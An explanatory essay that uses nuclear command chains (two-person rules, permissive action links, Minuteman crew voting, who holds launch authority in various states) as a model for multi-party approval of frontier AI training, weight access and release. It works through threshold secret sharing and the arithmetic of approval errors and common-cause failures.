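# Nuclear command chains as a model for multi-party approval of frontier AI

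## How nuclear command works and why it is compared with AI

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures and equipment through which a state orders, carries out or prevents the use of its nuclear weapons. Nine states are known to have such weapons, and the American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that it includes about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising it from 2025 through 2034. The system is meant to let the president get a valid order to the forces even while under attack, and to stop everyone else from using the weapons.

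Some AI governance researchers are interested in this system. They worry about frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, and ask whether certain steps with such a model should need multi-party authorisation, in which two or more separate people or bodies must approve a step before a system permits it. Nuclear forces have used arrangements of this kind for decades. How far the example helps depends on what each link in the nuclear chain does.

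### From warning to weapon

The Congressional Research Service estimates that long-range missiles fired from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and that missiles from submarines close to the coast might take half that. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces what would happen in that time.

The warning comes from satellites with infrared sensors, which detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to three places: the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars can pick up the missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch. The system uses both because heat sensors and radars work on different physical principles, so a fault in one should not look like an attack on the other.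 But the president may decide before the radar data arrives.

Meanwhile, officers open an emergency conference and add increasingly senior people until they reach the president. When the president wants to discuss striking back, the Pentagon command centre convenes a formal decision conference. A military aide always stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase containing communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. Analysts estimate that the president has less than ten minutes left to decide.

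To give the order, the president reads out a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The code only shows the command centre that the speaker is the president. It doesn't unlock anything, so the common name "nuclear codes" is misleading.

The command centre then turns the decision into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Sending it can take as little as a minute.

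The launch crew that receives the order opens a safe, takes out a sealed card and compares its codes with those in the message. Through this step, called authentication, the crew checks that the order comes from someone entitled to give it and has not been altered. Crews of land-based missiles then enter the number of the plan, unlock the missiles with the codes they have just received and turn their keys together at the set time. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, and key turns by two crews are enough to launch. A submarine launch reportedly requires four officers. Land-based missiles can launch about two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles can launch after about 15.

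The weapon itself is the last link in the command chain. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, describes two independent switches inside a modern warhead. One opens only on a signal that a human has to enter and that the weapon does not store. The other opens only when sensors show that the warhead is following its expected flight path. Once a missile has launched, nobody can recall or disarm it.

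The president can also initiate an order when no attack is under way. The order would pass through the same links, but without the time pressure, and former officials told Knight-Boyle that the officers receiving it would use the time to ask questions.

### The always/never dilemma

The chain must ensure that weapons always work when their use is properly ordered and that nobody ever uses them otherwise. These two demands conflict, and Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, credit the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this conflict the always/never dilemma.

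American planners put numbers on parts of both demands. On the "never" side, the Department of Defense requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any credible accident. On the "always" side, Strategic Command tests how likely crews are to receive a valid message and carry it out, according to a newly released instruction quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026). The "never" figures don't cover deliberate misuse by an insider, which is much harder to express as a probability. The department relies on codes, rules and staff screening to prevent it.

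A state cannot maximise both its readiness to retaliate and its protection against accidental or unauthorised use, because the two goals conflict. *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (Arceneaux, 2021) gives an example. A government that fears a surprise attack may keep its weapons fully assembled so that they are ready at once, but this removes a barrier to accidents and to a commander acting alone. A government that fears its own commanders more can store the weapons in pieces, but it then needs longer to respond, and an enemy has longer to destroy them. The same trade-off applies to the command system. If only the leader can release the weapons, an enemy who kills the leader or cuts communications may prevent any retaliation. If local commanders can release them, retaliation is more assured, but an unauthorised launch is also easier.

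Scholars usually call these two arrangements assertive and delegative control. Arceneaux objects that the labels treat a state's arrangement as fixed, when it changes over time. Soldiers have to deliver the weapons, so every state that intends to use them must give soldiers the ability to do so at some point. States differ in whether they do this in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one.

### Authority and ability

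Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authority, the right to order an action, from ability, the physical or technical power to carry it out. In most nuclear states, and perhaps all, authority is held much higher in the chain of command than ability.

In the United States, the authority to order a nuclear launch is almost entirely separate from the ability to carry it out. The president has sole authority to order a launch but no means of firing a missile. The crew has the missile, the keys and the training, but needs a code from outside. The two-person rule divides the ability further by forbidding anyone to be alone with a critical system or act on it alone, so a single officer at the bottom of the chain can do little even with the code.

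These safeguards protect well against a launch by an unauthorized person, but they do far less to prevent a bad decision by the person with authority. Davis (2019), a former senior Pentagon official, complains in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* that most of the work has gone into carrying out whatever the president decides, and much less into making sure that the decision is legitimate, rational and well informed.

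### What there is to approve in AI

An AI model has no single moment that corresponds to a launch. Knowing what a model physically is helps clarify what several parties might be asked to approve.

Developers train a model by feeding it huge amounts of data and adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until its outputs improve. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Running it takes far less computing power than training it. As a rule of thumb, a language model with N weights takes about 2N arithmetic operations to run for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training takes about 6N per token, because the computer also works backwards through the model to find how to adjust each weight. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations and producing an answer of T tokens takes about 2NT, a ratio of 3D/T.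 With 10 trillion tokens of training data and an answer of 1,000 tokens, training takes about 30 billion times as many operations as producing the answer.

In total, most AI computing power goes into running models, because popular models serve so many people (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). But control depends on how much computing power a single use takes. A rule that keeps someone away from a cluster of thousands of chips can stop them from training a frontier model, but not from running a stolen one on a much smaller machine.

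"Approving a frontier AI capability" can refer to at least five decisions, and some are much easier to reverse than others.

| Decision | Example | Can the company take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | A company wants to use thousands of chips for several months to build a model bigger than its last | Largely: it can halt the run, though partly trained versions remain |
| Opening the weights file | An engineer asks to decrypt the stored file and load it in a second data centre | Only if nobody has copied the decrypted file |
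| Releasing the model | A company offers the model through a website, or publishes the weights for anyone to download | Yes for the website, no for the published weights |
| Switching off safeguards for a vetted user | A vaccine laboratory, whose identity and purpose the company has checked, wants answers about dangerous viruses that other users cannot get | For future questions, yes; the laboratory keeps the answers it has |
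| Shutting the model down | A company withdraws a model after finding that criminals use it to break into hospital networks | Yes: it can restart the model |

Shutting a model down requires stop authority, the power to halt or forbid an action, while the other decisions require start authority, the power to permit one. The two need not require the same number of people. Of these decisions, publishing the weights most resembles a missile launch, because no later order can undo it.

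### Where the comparison comes from, and where it strains

In February 2024, Sastry and 18 colleagues from AI companies, universities and research institutes discussed dividing the "start switch" for risky training runs among several parties, citing permissive action links on nuclear weapons as a precedent. They called the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios.

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Sastry and colleagues describe it as a system that requires several authorised people, but the Department of Defense defines it by the code alone and doesn't mention how many people must take part. The difference matters because the lock and the rule about who may operate it are separate safeguards, and a system can have the first without the second. An AI company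 could encrypt its model weights well and still give the only key to one administrator.

The purposes also differ somewhat. Multi-party control of a training run is partly meant to improve the decision itself, by putting the riskiest runs under closer scrutiny. Davis finds this aim neglected in the nuclear system. The nuclear chain is a more useful model for delivering a decision and keeping outsiders from faking one than for deciding well.

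Beyond that, three differences between warheads and software put the comparison under strain.

Unlike a nuclear weapon, a weights file can be copied. A stolen warhead is missing from where it was kept, and recovering it ends the problem. American security policy relies on this by requiring guards to keep intruders away from the weapons and, if that fails, to do whatever it takes to get them back. Recovering a stolen weights file achieves nothing if the thief has made another copy. A PAL also stays on a stolen weapon, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can run an unencrypted copy of the weights. A theft can therefore permanently separate the ability to use a model from the authority to use it.

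Launches are also rare, while a model is in use all the time. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a procedure that requires many people for every order disrupts little daily work. A popular model answers questions from millions of people, and no committee could approve each answer. Approval by several parties is therefore practical only for occasional decisions, such as those in the table, and other safeguards have to cover everything that happens between them. A commercial model also runs until somebody stops it, unlike nuclear weapons, which sit idle until an order comes.

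The Pentagon maintains what it calls the "thin-line", a minimum set of communication links meant to keep the president and the commanders connected through any attack. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, another chapter of the same Department of Defense handbook, lists satellites that resist jamming and can work through the effects of nuclear explosions, along with aircraft that take over if the command centres on the ground are lost. Hackers posed little threat to older equipment because it was not connected to the internet. An AI company normally sends its approvals over commercial cloud services and the office networks its staff use for everything else.

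This last difference is one of degree and is probably shrinking. The nuclear system also uses some ordinary telephone lines and commercial satellites, and the Department of Defense expects cyber risks to grow as it moves more equipment to internet protocols. But the nuclear system keeps the thin-line as a path that should still work when the everyday one fails. An AI company that wanted the same assurance would have to build a second channel for approvals, separate from the network an intruder is most likely to enter first.

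## Dividing control among several people

The two-person rule, which stops any single officer from carrying out a launch, covers several different arrangements. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes three of them. A task may physically need two people because it takes two keys or two halves of a code. The law may require a second official to accompany whoever gives the order and verify it. Or a state may run two chains of command, such as one for the missiles and one for the warheads, and require an order through each. American missile crews work under the first arrangement, and the Air Force has published details of how it works.

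### Inside a launch control centre

Two officers run each underground launch control centre for Minuteman missiles, America's land-based nuclear missiles. The safe that holds their sealed card of codes has two locks, and each officer can open only one. Both must agree that an order is genuine before they send any command to a missile.

The crew must next enable the missile before turning its keys. An officer quoted in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* compares enabling it to cocking a pistol. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how the key turn worked at Delta One, a centre that is now a museum. Two launch keys lay in a small red safe above the deputy's console. Each officer took one and strapped into a chair. They read the launch codes aloud to each other and turned the keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person couldn't reach both. Today's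 consoles have one key and three switches, and the two officers must turn all four at once.

The US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) also govern the people involved. One of the two officers on shift may sleep, but both must be awake, and able to detect an unauthorised act, whenever the sealed codes are accessible, the blast door is open or almost any visitor is inside. An officer may sleep during a visit by the wing commander, unless that commander has read the Air Force's own studies of how an unauthorised launch might happen. The rules thus keep knowledge of how to launch a weapon apart from access to the means of doing so, which two keys alone would not do. No courier may carry a combination of codes that would reveal how to launch a weapon, and anyone who has seen the current codes needs an escort to enter a control centre or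 a silo.

### Votes across a squadron

Two officers could still conspire, so a crew's key turn does not launch missiles immediately. It sends them a vote, and they normally need a second vote from another crew, as Wiese explains. One vote can go to any number of missiles in the squadron, according to a photo caption in Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. At Delta One, the second vote could also come from a command aircraft.

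A single vote may still be enough to launch. The 1996 rules require a "one-vote timer", which gives the other centres time to notice a lone launch command and inhibit it. The minimum setting was 30 minutes for two of the missile systems then in service and six hours for a third. The rules don't specify what happens when the timer runs out, but a deadline for inhibiting makes sense only if the lone vote then takes effect. Lewis and Tertrais support this reading when they note, citing the nuclear command expert Bruce Blair, that one centre with two officers can in some circumstances launch up to 50 missiles.

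A launch needs votes from two of a squadron's five crews, or from one crew if nobody inhibits its vote in time. The one-crew exception probably serves the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, because it would let the crew in one centre carry out an order after an attack had destroyed the other four.

Several rules keep that exception from becoming a loophole. Crews who see signs of a launch command but have no authenticated order must start inhibiting it immediately. At least two centres must normally be able to monitor and inhibit every missile. If one centre can command a missile and no other can stop it, technicians must lock the missile's safety switch by hand. When a squadron has only one centre left, that centre's launch panel may normally hold only the code for inhibiting, so its crew can stop a launch but not start one. Higher alert levels relax this restriction, but a second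 crew must then join the first as soon as the situation permits.

The power to stop a launch is also limited. According to Wiese, several centres together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. Knight-Boyle points out that because two votes are enough, the missiles would still launch if six of the ten officers refused to turn their keys.

### One person at the top

Launch crews cannot judge the president's decision. They sit underground without knowing why an order has come, and they presume that orders from above are legal. The Air Force also screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons. Wiese explains that the screening removes people who seem too likely to launch without an order and people who seem too unlikely to turn their keys when ordered. The second officer therefore guards against an unauthorized launch by the first, but does not check the president.

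Presidential control began as a restraint on the military. The historian Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, traces it to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Harry Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his explicit approval. The National Security Council made this formal policy in 1948. Officials assumed that generals would be more willing than civilians to use the bomb, and Wellerstein thinks they were probably right at least through the 1960s. Nobody seems to have shown that civilian control had to rest with one person. In 1962, John F. Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the decision to be the president's: "History had given him this power."

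The US president doesn't have to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear strike. Many Americans believe that the defence secretary has to agree. Lewis and Tertrais found official statements that put the secretary in the chain of command, but William Perry, a former defence secretary, says an order can bypass the secretary, who has no authority to stop it.

Critics have proposed various second approvers. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in 2025 would require Congress to approve any nuclear first strike. Another, from Representative Scott Peters, would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would add a certificate of legality from the attorney general, except when the country is under attack. Knight-Boyle warns that, with this exception, officials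 might lose precious minutes arguing over whether an attack counts as under way. She also objects to giving unelected officials an effective veto over an elected president.

A proposal from three members of the Union of Concerned Scientists avoids the second problem. As Wellerstein describes it, the president would need the agreement of the two politicians next in line for the presidency, usually the vice president and the House Speaker, who both hold elected office. If nobody could reach them in time, the president would decide alone.

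### Countries that share the decision

India's system appears collective because only the Political Council, a group of senior ministers under the prime minister, may authorise nuclear use, but the armed forces' 2017 doctrine gives the final decision to the prime minister alone. Lewis and Tertrais think the national security adviser may have to authenticate the order. The adviser would then be a second person in the chain of command, but would have no vote on the decision.

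Pakistan divides control further, at least on paper. Lewis and Tertrais wrote in 2019 that its National Command Authority consisted of five politicians, including the prime minister as chair, and four military chiefs. Members were to seek consensus but could decide by majority if they failed to reach it. Lewis and Tertrais suspected that the military really decided, because it held a majority on the committee for nuclear use. Their own count doesn't show a majority. It gives five civilians and four officers, or five officers if the head of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the weapons, is included. The army may still have more influence than its seats alone would give it.

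A 2025 amendment to Pakistan's constitution gave the army chief a second post as chief of defence forces. He also gained full command over the Strategic Plans Division, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). An Asia Times article calls the reform organisational housekeeping, arguing that the top of the system remains civilian and that the prime minister appoints the commander of the new National Strategic Command. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif gave that post to General Aamer Raza in July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026). Both accounts of the reform can be right, because a committee can keep the authority to decide while one officer gains command of the people who would carry out its decision.

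Russia, France and Israel may divide the decision more firmly, although outsiders know little for certain. Russian doctrine gives the decision to the president, but Wellerstein believes that three officials (the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff) carry briefcases for authorising a strike and that at least two of them must act. It is not known whether the president must be one of the two. In one account of the French system, the president and the head of his military staff each hold half of the unlocking code. In Israel, the prime minister and the defence minister reportedly must both consent. When one politician holds both posts, as has often happened, another minister takes the second role.

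China has no such substitute. The heads of two committees must reportedly approve nuclear use, but one leader heads both, so in practice he decides alone. Wellerstein concludes that no system should let one person fill two posts meant to check each other.

Some of the firmest divisions of control have been between allies. In 1963 Canada accepted American nuclear warheads for its Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles under dual-key control, so neither country could use them without the other. Britain had a similar arrangement for the Thor missiles based there from 1959 to 1963. A British officer's key launched the missile, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Neither officer could give the other orders, because they answered to different governments. But the veto covered only the shared weapons, and an American president could still order the use of all other American nuclear weapons alone.

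### Arguments for and against a group decision

The main argument for a single decision-maker is speed, since a group needs time that a leader under attack may not have. Wellerstein takes this seriously, above all for India and Pakistan. A second argument is that requiring two people to agree could weaken deterrence, because an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one of them. Wellerstein would let control pass to one person under conditions fixed in advance, as the Union of Concerned Scientists proposal does. This would remove much of the enemy's incentive, but it would also give a leader who wants to act alone a reason to make the others unreachable.

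Wellerstein finds the remaining arguments weaker. Some people hold that such a grave decision needs one decisive mind, as a ship needs one captain. He traces the comparison to Plato, who used it to defend dictatorship, and replies that states can be run in many other ways. Others defend sole authority as a form of civilian control over the military, but a rule could require two civilians. Relying on generals to refuse a bad order arguably damages civilian control more, since it gives the military an unofficial veto. Wellerstein also asks why, if people feel safe because somebody would stop a reckless president, we don't say in advance who that is.

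Wellerstein's case against sole authority rests mostly on human fallibility. He worries more about a president making a terrible choice in a crisis, perhaps with aggressive advisers in the room, than about one suddenly going mad. But he doesn't assume that a group would always do better. Small groups are prone to groupthink, and members of large groups may leave the responsibility to others. Members of Congress have sometimes been more eager for war than the president. He thinks leaving the decision to one person is dangerous, but he doesn't settle on an alternative.

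### What an AI company could copy

AI companies can easily copy the lower half of the nuclear command chain. Cloud providers already sell software that blocks a sensitive operation until a set number of named people approve it, and an AI company can use the same method when an employee asks to open a file of model weights.

The Minuteman rules suggest three refinements. The second employee should understand the request well enough to notice something wrong with it. Whoever prepares the access keys should not be able to use them. When too few approvers are available, those who remain should still be able to stop an operation but not start one.

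The one-vote timer is a poor model for approving AI releases. It makes sense if the last surviving crew may have to retaliate after an attack, but no comparable emergency forces a company to release a model. If a second approver hasn't answered, the request should remain pending.

Dividing a chief executive's decision is harder, and the nuclear example offers little practical guidance because most nuclear states leave the final decision to one person. Their practice is only weak evidence against dividing the decision in AI. Presidents keep sole authority largely because they may have less than ten minutes to decide, whereas a training run takes months and a company can postpone a release. Chief executives are also not elected, so the objection that a second approver would overrule an elected leader does not apply to them. Speed matters when shutting a model down, so it makes sense to let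 one person stop a model but require several to start or release one. Shared decisions still carry the risks of groupthink and shirked responsibility, which are as likely in a boardroom as in a cabinet.

### What makes a second approver independent

A second approver adds little protection if the first can instruct, replace or mislead them. The most basic way to separate approvers is therefore to have them work for different employers. Truman kept atomic bombs with a civilian agency rather than the military. India long left its warheads with civilian scientific agencies until an order came, although its 2017 doctrine puts the warheads under the military's nuclear command. In an AI company, a head of security whom the chief executive can dismiss is a useful check on engineers but a weak one on the chief executive. An approver from outside the company, such as a regulator, is harder to pressure.

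An approver with a different employer also needs a legal duty to judge the request. American officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, but a launch crew can confirm only that an order is genuine, not that it is lawful. Under Betts and Waxman's plan, the attorney general would have an explicit duty to decide whether the order was legal. The president could still dismiss the attorney general, but could not dismiss the vice president or the Speaker. An outside approver for AI would likewise need a duty to assess the risk, access to the test results and protection from dismissal for saying no.

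Separate locations and equipment protect against intruders and coercion. Missile crews vote from different centres, so someone who seizes one centre controls only one vote. Distance protects two managers in different cities much less if they share a login system, because an intruder who controls that system can approve requests in both their names. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. To avoid it, approvers need separate devices and accounts run by different administrators, and a way to check what they are approving without relying on the person asking.

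## How many approvals to require

An organisation that has found independent approvers must still decide how many of them have to agree. This is the always/never dilemma in a form simple enough to analyse with arithmetic. If the organisation requires too few approvals, an intruder who controls one or two people can get an action approved, but if it requires too many, one person on a long flight can hold up a legitimate request.

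Most systems use a threshold scheme, written k-of-n, which requires any k of n holders to act together. Minuteman, which needs votes from two of its five crews, is a 2-of-5 scheme except for the one-vote timer.

### Splitting a key

The simplest way to enforce a threshold is to have software count the approvals, but anyone who controls the software can skip the count. A stronger method splits the secret key among several holders, so nobody has the whole key until enough of them combine their pieces.

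*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, the cabinet needs a separate lock for every possible group of five, which nobody in that group can open but each of the other six scientists can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist carries 252 keys.

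Shamir's alternative uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line q(x) = 7 + 3x. Numbers wrap around to 0 after 10, so 13 becomes 2 and 16 becomes 5. The first holder receives q(1) = 10, the second q(2) = 2 and the third q(3) = 5.

If the first and third holders meet, they know the line goes from 10 to 5 in two steps. On this clock that is a rise of 6, or 3 per step, so one step back from 10 gives the secret, 7. The second holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because all they know is that the line passes through 2 at x = 2. For each of the eleven possible secrets, exactly one slope fits that point, and all the slopes were equally likely.

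A higher threshold needs a curve with more random coefficients. For a threshold of k, the curve is a polynomial of degree k − 1 whose constant term is the secret D, and the clock has a prime number p of hours, larger than both D and n. Any k holders with points (xᵢ, yᵢ) can compute

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i \prod_{j \neq i} \frac{x_j}{x_j - x_i} \pmod p$$

With k − 1 points, every value of D remains equally likely, however much computing power the attacker has.

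Shamir favoured schemes with n = 2k − 1, such as 2-of-3 and 3-of-5. The holders can still recover the key after losing k − 1 pieces, and a thief who steals k − 1 pieces learns nothing about it. The holders can also replace all the pieces without changing the key, by drawing a new curve through the same secret, so a thief can't combine pieces stolen before the change with pieces stolen after it.

The scheme's weak points are outside its mathematics. Schneier on Security's *Sharing Secrets Among Friends* (1992) warns that the scheme is only as good as the random number generator that produces the coefficients. Whoever creates the pieces also sees the whole secret. The full key also has to exist somewhere when the holders use it. Shamir imagined a cheque-signing machine that rebuilds a company's key from any three executives' cards and later destroys it. A machine that decrypts model weights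 could work the same way, but an intruder who controlled it while it held the key would get the key, and destroying the key afterwards would not retrieve a copied file.

### Rules that need two groups

A plain threshold treats all holders as interchangeable. If three employees of an AI company and two regulators hold the pieces under a 3-of-5 rule, the company can act alone.

Simmons worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design American nuclear weapons, and he took the two-person rule as his model in *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (1990). A spare device protects against random breakdowns, but a person may fail deliberately and in secret, so the protection has to come from requiring another person's agreement. He also described rules that a simple threshold can't express. A treaty might require approval from two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team,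 with no number of extra Russian approvals making up for a missing American one. This can be built by making the key the sum of a Russian number and an American number, then splitting each number among the members of its team.

Other organisations want a senior person's approval to count for more. Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* gives the example of a missile that any two colonels or any three majors can launch. One colonel and two majors should also be able to launch it, but they couldn't if each rank had its own scheme. Shamir had suggested giving senior people more pieces of the secret. Simmons objected that this leaves the most senior people with the largest amount of secret material to protect, and designed schemes in which everyone holds one piece of the same size.

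He also considered a missile battery with twelve officers. In peacetime, all twelve together should be unable to launch. In a crisis, their commander may want any two of them to be able to launch, in case an enemy destroys the headquarters. Simmons's solution is to give the officers twelve pieces of the launch code in peacetime, which are useless until the commander sends one more. Withdrawing permission later requires changing the code, because otherwise the officers could still launch. A regulator could use the same design by keeping the activating piece for a model release while company staff hold the others.

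Simmons explains in *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* that the designer of a shared control scheme specifies which groups may act and the largest acceptable chance that any other group succeeds. With a long enough key, the chance of guessing it is negligible. The chance that an attacker bribes, hacks or deceives enough holders is much larger, and cryptography doesn't reduce it.

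### Two kinds of error

Let c be the chance that a given holder is compromised, meaning that an attacker controls the person or their key. Let u be the chance that a holder is unreachable when needed. If the holders are independent of one another, the chance of a wrongful action is the chance that at least k of them are compromised:

$$W = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} c^i (1-c)^{n-i}$$

The chance of failing to act is the chance that fewer than k are reachable:

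$$F = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i} (1-u)^i u^{n-i}$$

Here $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose i people from n. Suppose c = 0.02 and u = 0.05. Under a 2-of-3 rule, an attacker can control exactly two holders in three ways, each with probability 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98. Adding the small chance of controlling all three gives 0.0012.

| Rule | Wrongful action | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.02 | 0.05 |
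| 2-of-2 | 0.0004 | 0.0975 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.0012 | 0.0073 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.00008 | 0.0012 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.0000008 | 0.0226 |

Requiring a second approver makes a wrongful action 50 times less likely but nearly doubles the chance of failing to act. Letting any two of three people approve removes most of that increase. A 3-of-5 rule does better than 2-of-3 on both counts, because an attacker needs three approvers instead of two and the group can still act with two people absent instead of one.

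Raising the threshold without adding people is a harder choice, because moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 lowers the chance of a wrongful action by about 0.00008 but raises the chance of failing to act by about 0.021. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if a wrongful action would do more than about 280 times as much harm as a blocked legitimate one. The ratio could easily be that high for publishing a dangerous model's weights, which nobody can undo, but it is very unlikely to be for opening the weights file for routine maintenance.

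The figures for failing to act are somewhat too low, because a compromised holder can also refuse to approve. With both problems included, the probability that a holder fails to give an honest approval is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069. The chance of a blocked action then rises to 0.0136 for 2-of-3 and 0.0030 for 3-of-5.

Electrical engineers faced the same two errors in relays, the switches used in telephone exchanges and early computers. A faulty relay may fail to close when it should, or close when it should not. Two relays in series pass a current only if both close, which is a 2-of-2 rule, while two in parallel pass it if either closes. Each arrangement reduces one error and increases the other, but a combination can reduce both. With the error rates used above, a circuit of two series pairs connected in parallel closes wrongly with probability 0.0008 and fails to close with probability 0.0095,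 compared with 0.02 and 0.05 for a single relay. The human equivalent is two pairs of approvers, where either pair can authorise an action if both its members approve.

Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, proved that an engineer can make a circuit as reliable as desired by properly arranging enough poor relays. *Brick-wall lattice paths and applications* (2018) explains that they treated the relays as independent. Approvers who share an employer, a login system and a briefing are not independent, so a company cannot rely on this result to make its approvals as safe as it likes by adding approvers.

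### One fault that reaches everyone

Suppose there is a 0.005 chance that a shared fault compromises every holder at once. The chance of a wrongful action becomes 0.005 + 0.995W. For 2-of-3 it rises from 0.0012 to about 0.0062, and for 3-of-5 from 0.00008 to about 0.0051. Going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 now cuts the risk by less than a fifth, compared with a factor of 15 when holders are independent. Adding more holders cannot bring the risk below 0.005.

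NASA engineers face the same limit when they install backup equipment. Jones (2025) writes in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that redundancy cannot reduce the chance of failure below the chance of a common-cause failure. He estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little reliability.

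Engineers often account for this with a "beta factor", the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with the others. A literature review co-written by Punnekkat calls this the de facto standard method because an international safety standard, IEC 61508, includes it. If a tenth of each holder's 0.02 risk is shared, the chance of a wrongful action under 3-of-5 is about 0.0021, still 26 times the figure for independent holders. The 0.005 in the main example corresponds to a beta factor of about a fifth. The higher factor may well suit approval systems better, since equipment breaks down by accident but an attacker looks for the weakness that all the approvers share.

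The system that counts the votes is one such weakness. *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958) describes how John von Neumann tried to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Repeating a calculation and taking a majority vote isn't enough, because unreliable parts also have to count the vote. Von Neumann got around this by multiplying the voting parts too, but in one example, cutting an error rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10²⁰ took 60,000 times as many parts. An approval system normally uses one program to display the request and another to count the signatures. An attacker who alters either may defeat every holder at once, as happened to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025.

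Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, physically separating the units, and avoiding shared control, power or location. Simmons's two-group rule illustrates how much such separation could reduce risk. Suppose a company and a regulator each provide three holders, and an action needs two approvals from each side. Each side has its own 0.005 chance of a fault that compromises all three of its holders, and no fault affects both sides. An attacker must defeat both groups, each with probability 0.0062, so the chance of a wrongful action is about 0.00004. With the same six people under a plain 4-of-6 rule, the chance would be about 0.0006, because an attacker who captured one side would need only one more person. However, the two-group rule fails to act more often, with probability 0.0144 instead of 0.0022.

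This protection disappears if both sides rely on the same information. A regulator who reads only the company's test report can be misled along with the company's approvers.

### When more people make things worse

Adding people may make a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could increase the danger it was meant to reduce, and gave three reasons.

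The first is common-cause failure, with an insider as the cause. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests Sagan's argument by simulation, and an earlier version explains it with aircraft engines. More engines make it less likely that all of them stop, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the plane. Similarly, if each person has a 0.02 chance of being compromised, a team of five has a 0.096 chance of including at least one compromised person, and a team of twenty has a 0.33 chance. A 3-of-5 rule contains the danger as long as each insider has only one vote, but it offers much less protection if an insider can watch colleagues type their passwords.

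Sagan's second reason is shirking. People take less care when they expect others to catch a mistake. In his illustrative model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards would stop an attack 84% of the time, five would stop it 56% of the time, and six would never stop it. Approvers could follow the same pattern if each assumes that somebody else has read the safety tests.

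The size of this effect depends heavily on the assumptions. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) also tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added, instead of subtracting 15 points. The group's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there over a wide range of group sizes. Bunn found no public data showing which curve was more accurate, but he thought a collapse at six guards was implausible because many sites have large guard forces.

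The third reason is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take bigger risks. An AI company might train a more dangerous model than it otherwise would because five people must approve its release.

Ghaffarzadegan's simulations supported the first two reasons more than the third. Adding guards could reduce security because some might be insiders, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation didn't reduce security by itself, but it left the system more exposed to insiders. The insider result is partly due to the assumption that an organisation hires more guards without increasing its capacity to supervise them. A company would be in a similar position if it appointed ten approvers and screened them no more thoroughly than its other staff.

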